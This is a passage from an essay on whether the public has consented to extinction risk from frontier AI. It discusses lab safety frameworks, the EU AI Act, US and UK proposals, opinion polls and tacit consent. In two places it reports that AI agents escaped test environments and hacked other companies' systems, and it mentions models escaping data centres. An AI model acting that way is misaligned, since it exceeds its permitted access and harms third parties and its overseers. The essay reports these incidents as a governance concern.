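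Google reveals the least about who decides. Its framework has one paragraph on governance, which mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't say who makes the final decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a generally favourable review of the framework, calls this part thin and finds little accountability to outsiders. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, an article on a Russian technology site, reports that Google was about to move some 90 people who assess the risks of its Gemini models into its public policy and government relations division. They may work as well there as before, but their findings could embarrass the company, which makes that division an odd place for them.

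Companies sometimes hold models back. On 30 September, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This shows that a company can put safety ahead of sales, at least for a while, but Google made the decision and can reverse it.

### What Europe can stop

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their developers up to three per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

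Developers can show that they comply with the act by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under the code, developers must set criteria for accepting each serious risk, including loss of control. They must define measurable levels, mainly of model capability, justify their choice, leave a margin of safety, and proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. The code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet these requirements, which explains why the framework has a procedure for accepting risk but no maximum probability.

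Under the code, a developer therefore still chooses its own limit, but it must explain its choice to the Commission. The Commission can challenge that explanation, which is an improvement on a limit that nobody outside the company can question.

The Swedish farmer who had no say over the Trinity test would have an indirect say over AI today. She could vote for the European Parliament, which approves the members of the Commission, and the Commission could keep a model off the Swedish market. That would not protect her from extinction if a model escaped from a data centre in California, just as a Swedish ban on nuclear tests would not have kept a burning atmosphere out of Sweden. The Commission's best hope is that a company would change its plans rather than lose hundreds of millions of potential customers.

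It is also unclear whether the act covers testing before release, the most dangerous stage. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can stop a company from selling a model but can't stop the tests it runs beforehand.

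### Proposals in Washington and London

No US federal law requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. California requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI uses the same document to meet both California's and Europe's requirements. Californians can learn something about the risk from these frameworks, but the publication requirement doesn't give them a way to refuse the risk.

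Several bills would go further. According to The Next Web, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would establish oversight of advanced models. Oversight includes the power to refuse a risk only if the overseer can stop a model it considers too dangerous. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until safety rules are in place, and Senator Bernie Sanders announced his own bill to pause AI development. A pause comes closest to what Ellsberg wanted, because elected representatives would refuse the risk first and decide later whether to accept it.

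In November, Amodei proposed requiring developers to assess their risks and submit to outside testing, and letting the government block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his plan would let the public's representatives refuse a particular model. The plan has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

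A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was much weaker on this point. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic called that wording imprecise and promised to rewrite it.

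The government would find it very hard to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. Hubinger's ten per cent over a decade is roughly one per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly, and a judge might well not call that imminent. More importantly, nobody has a calculation for AI like Bethe's for nitrogen, so whichever side has to prove its case will usually lose. The burden of proof may therefore matter more than any threshold Congress could write into the law, because developers could usually release their systems if the government had to prove danger, but would usually have to wait if they had to prove safety themselves.

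OpenAI has moved towards accepting that burden, at least in principle. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be as thorough as the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI considers that a distant goal. Its November proposal for agreed limits on AI is vaguer. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be or how a company would pass the safety check.

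The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, addressed control most directly when he called on nations on 30 November to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes his plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

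Burnham has indicated that he wants international agreement on these principles before Britain passes its own AI law. They would not let British voters or ministers stop a model. AI could also remain under human control in Burnham's sense even if only a few executives controlled it. But a government that had signed such a compact would find it harder to argue that control of AI was not its concern.

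### Brakes and buy-in

By September, roughly 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web. Their request is more limited than a pause. They want the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Such tools might, for example, let one country check that another had slowed down.

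That is a request for a way to slow or stop AI development, and it does not settle who should decide to use it. Still, no government could enforce a refusal without some way of checking on developers, so the tools would help anyone who wanted the public to have a say. People who build AI for a living also think that a way to slow or stop it is missing.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton was among the first to sign, and more than 100,000 people have signed since.

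The second condition addresses Ellsberg's complaint more directly than any of the bills does. It would let the public reject superintelligence even if every scientist agreed that it was safe. But the statement does not define strong buy-in, which could mean support from 51 per cent or 90 per cent of the public, in the United States or worldwide. Since a majority vote is not consent, the condition is better understood as requiring a mandate.

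### What people tell pollsters

The Future of Life Institute published a poll with its statement. Because the institute campaigns for a ban, its results need to be compared with those of other sponsors. ControlAI, which also campaigns against superintelligence, commissioned a British poll from YouGov. Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants to keep America ahead of China and has no obvious reason to exaggerate support for caution. The Pew Research Center, which takes no side on AI, asked the most general question.

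| Sponsor | Sample and date (2025) | What people were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 American adults, September to October | When to develop superhuman AI | 64% chose either "never" or not until it is proven safe and controllable; 5% favoured fast, unregulated development |
| ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January | A law requiring developers to prove systems safe before release | 87% in favour |
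| ControlAI | Same poll | A ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | About 3,100 American adults, April to May | Rules for AI safety and data security, or faster development with fewer rules | 80% preferred the rules even if AI develops more slowly; 9% preferred speed |
| Pew | 5,023 American adults, June | Feelings about the growing use of AI in daily life | 50% more concerned than excited; 10% more excited than concerned |

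The two British results show how much wording matters. Support was 27 percentage points lower for banning smarter-than-human AI than for proving AI safe, although the same people answered both questions. Unlike agreeing that a product should be safe, supporting a ban means giving something up.

The institute's 64 per cent includes both people who never want superhuman AI and people who would welcome it once it was proved safe. Those groups would disagree sharply if there were a convincing proof. Many AI executives would say they too want superintelligence only if it is safe, so the figure doesn't necessarily show opposition to them.

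Gallup's question is better in this respect because it included a drawback, slower development, but it left out the lives that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will save. A respondent whose mother had an incurable disease might have answered differently if the question had included them.

None of these questions gave a probability of extinction, so the answers cannot show how large a risk people would tolerate. Somebody who wants AI "proven safe" might accept one chance in a million or insist on zero. Tolerance would also be hard to measure, because replies would probably depend heavily on the wording, as in Kahneman and Tversky's disease example. A pollster could describe Aaronson's two per cent as a 98 per cent chance that AI does not wipe out humanity, or as 160 million expected deaths.

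All four surveys are also more than a year old. They took place before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies and before millions of people read Hubinger's estimate. Opposition to AI may well have grown since, though AI has also advanced remarkably in that time, which could have made some people keener on it.

Despite these weaknesses, the polls are evidence against defending the developers by appeal to hypothetical consent, which assumes that people would accept the risk if asked. Pollsters have asked something close to that in two countries, and large majorities wanted more caution. The 5 per cent who favoured fast, unregulated development are too small a group to represent the public.

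### Whether silence is permission

A defender of the companies could reply that polls have no legal force, and that governments have consented on the public's behalf by not forbidding the work. On this view, people in a free country do not normally need permission to write software. Legislators know what AI developers are doing and could stop them, so if they choose not to, they have accepted the risk.

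This argument is better than the same argument about 1945, when only a handful of legislators knew the bomb existed. In September 2026 Senator Ted Cruz called the risk from AI "scary as hell", and Sanders arranged a briefing for senators on it. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, considered the warnings and rejected them, which is close to an official decision to let the companies continue. The Next Web reports that he thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the possible harms.

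But silence counts as agreement only under certain conditions. The philosopher A. John Simmons set out several in *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976). People must know that their agreement is in question. They need a reasonable time to object and a reasonably easy way to do it, and objecting must not harm them too much. If a chair proposes moving a meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none, the people present have agreed, but anyone who never heard the proposal has not.

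Congress meets the first condition because it now knows about the danger, but it is less clear that it has had enough time. Amodei wrote in June that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. Congress is still arguing over three or four bills, so it has not yet decided. If it debated the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and voted it down, the companies would have a much better claim to its permission.

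The meaning of a government's silence also depends on the rules already in place. In the United States, a manufacturer may not sell a new medicine until the drug regulator approves it, a rule Congress chose after medicines had killed people. A developer may release a new AI model that no law mentions, but that is only the default when nobody has made a rule, so it is weak evidence of what legislators think about extinction.

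The developers therefore have legal permission, in the sense that nobody has forbidden their work. A mandate would require a public body to have considered the risk and decided to accept it. For example, a man may be free to store fireworks in his garage because the council has never considered the matter, but that doesn't mean the council has accepted the risk to his neighbours' houses.

The companies have also undermined this defence. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to urgently "establish democratic governance for frontier AI", and Amodei wants a law that lets the government block models. They would hardly ask governments to start making these decisions if they thought governments already had.

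Even an explicit vote in Congress could give consent only for Americans. The United States, the European Union and Britain together have about a tenth of the world's people. China's government could restrain Chinese developers, but Chinese citizens cannot vote it out if it doesn't. Most other people depend on foreign officials whom they did not choose and may not trust. In a survey of 25 countries that Pew published in October 2025, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI well, compared with 37 per cent for the United States, where the most capable models come from, and 27 per cent for China.

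Burnham's compact would at least include more governments. India, Brazil, South Africa and the African Union belong to the G20, though Bangladesh, with more than 170 million people, does not.
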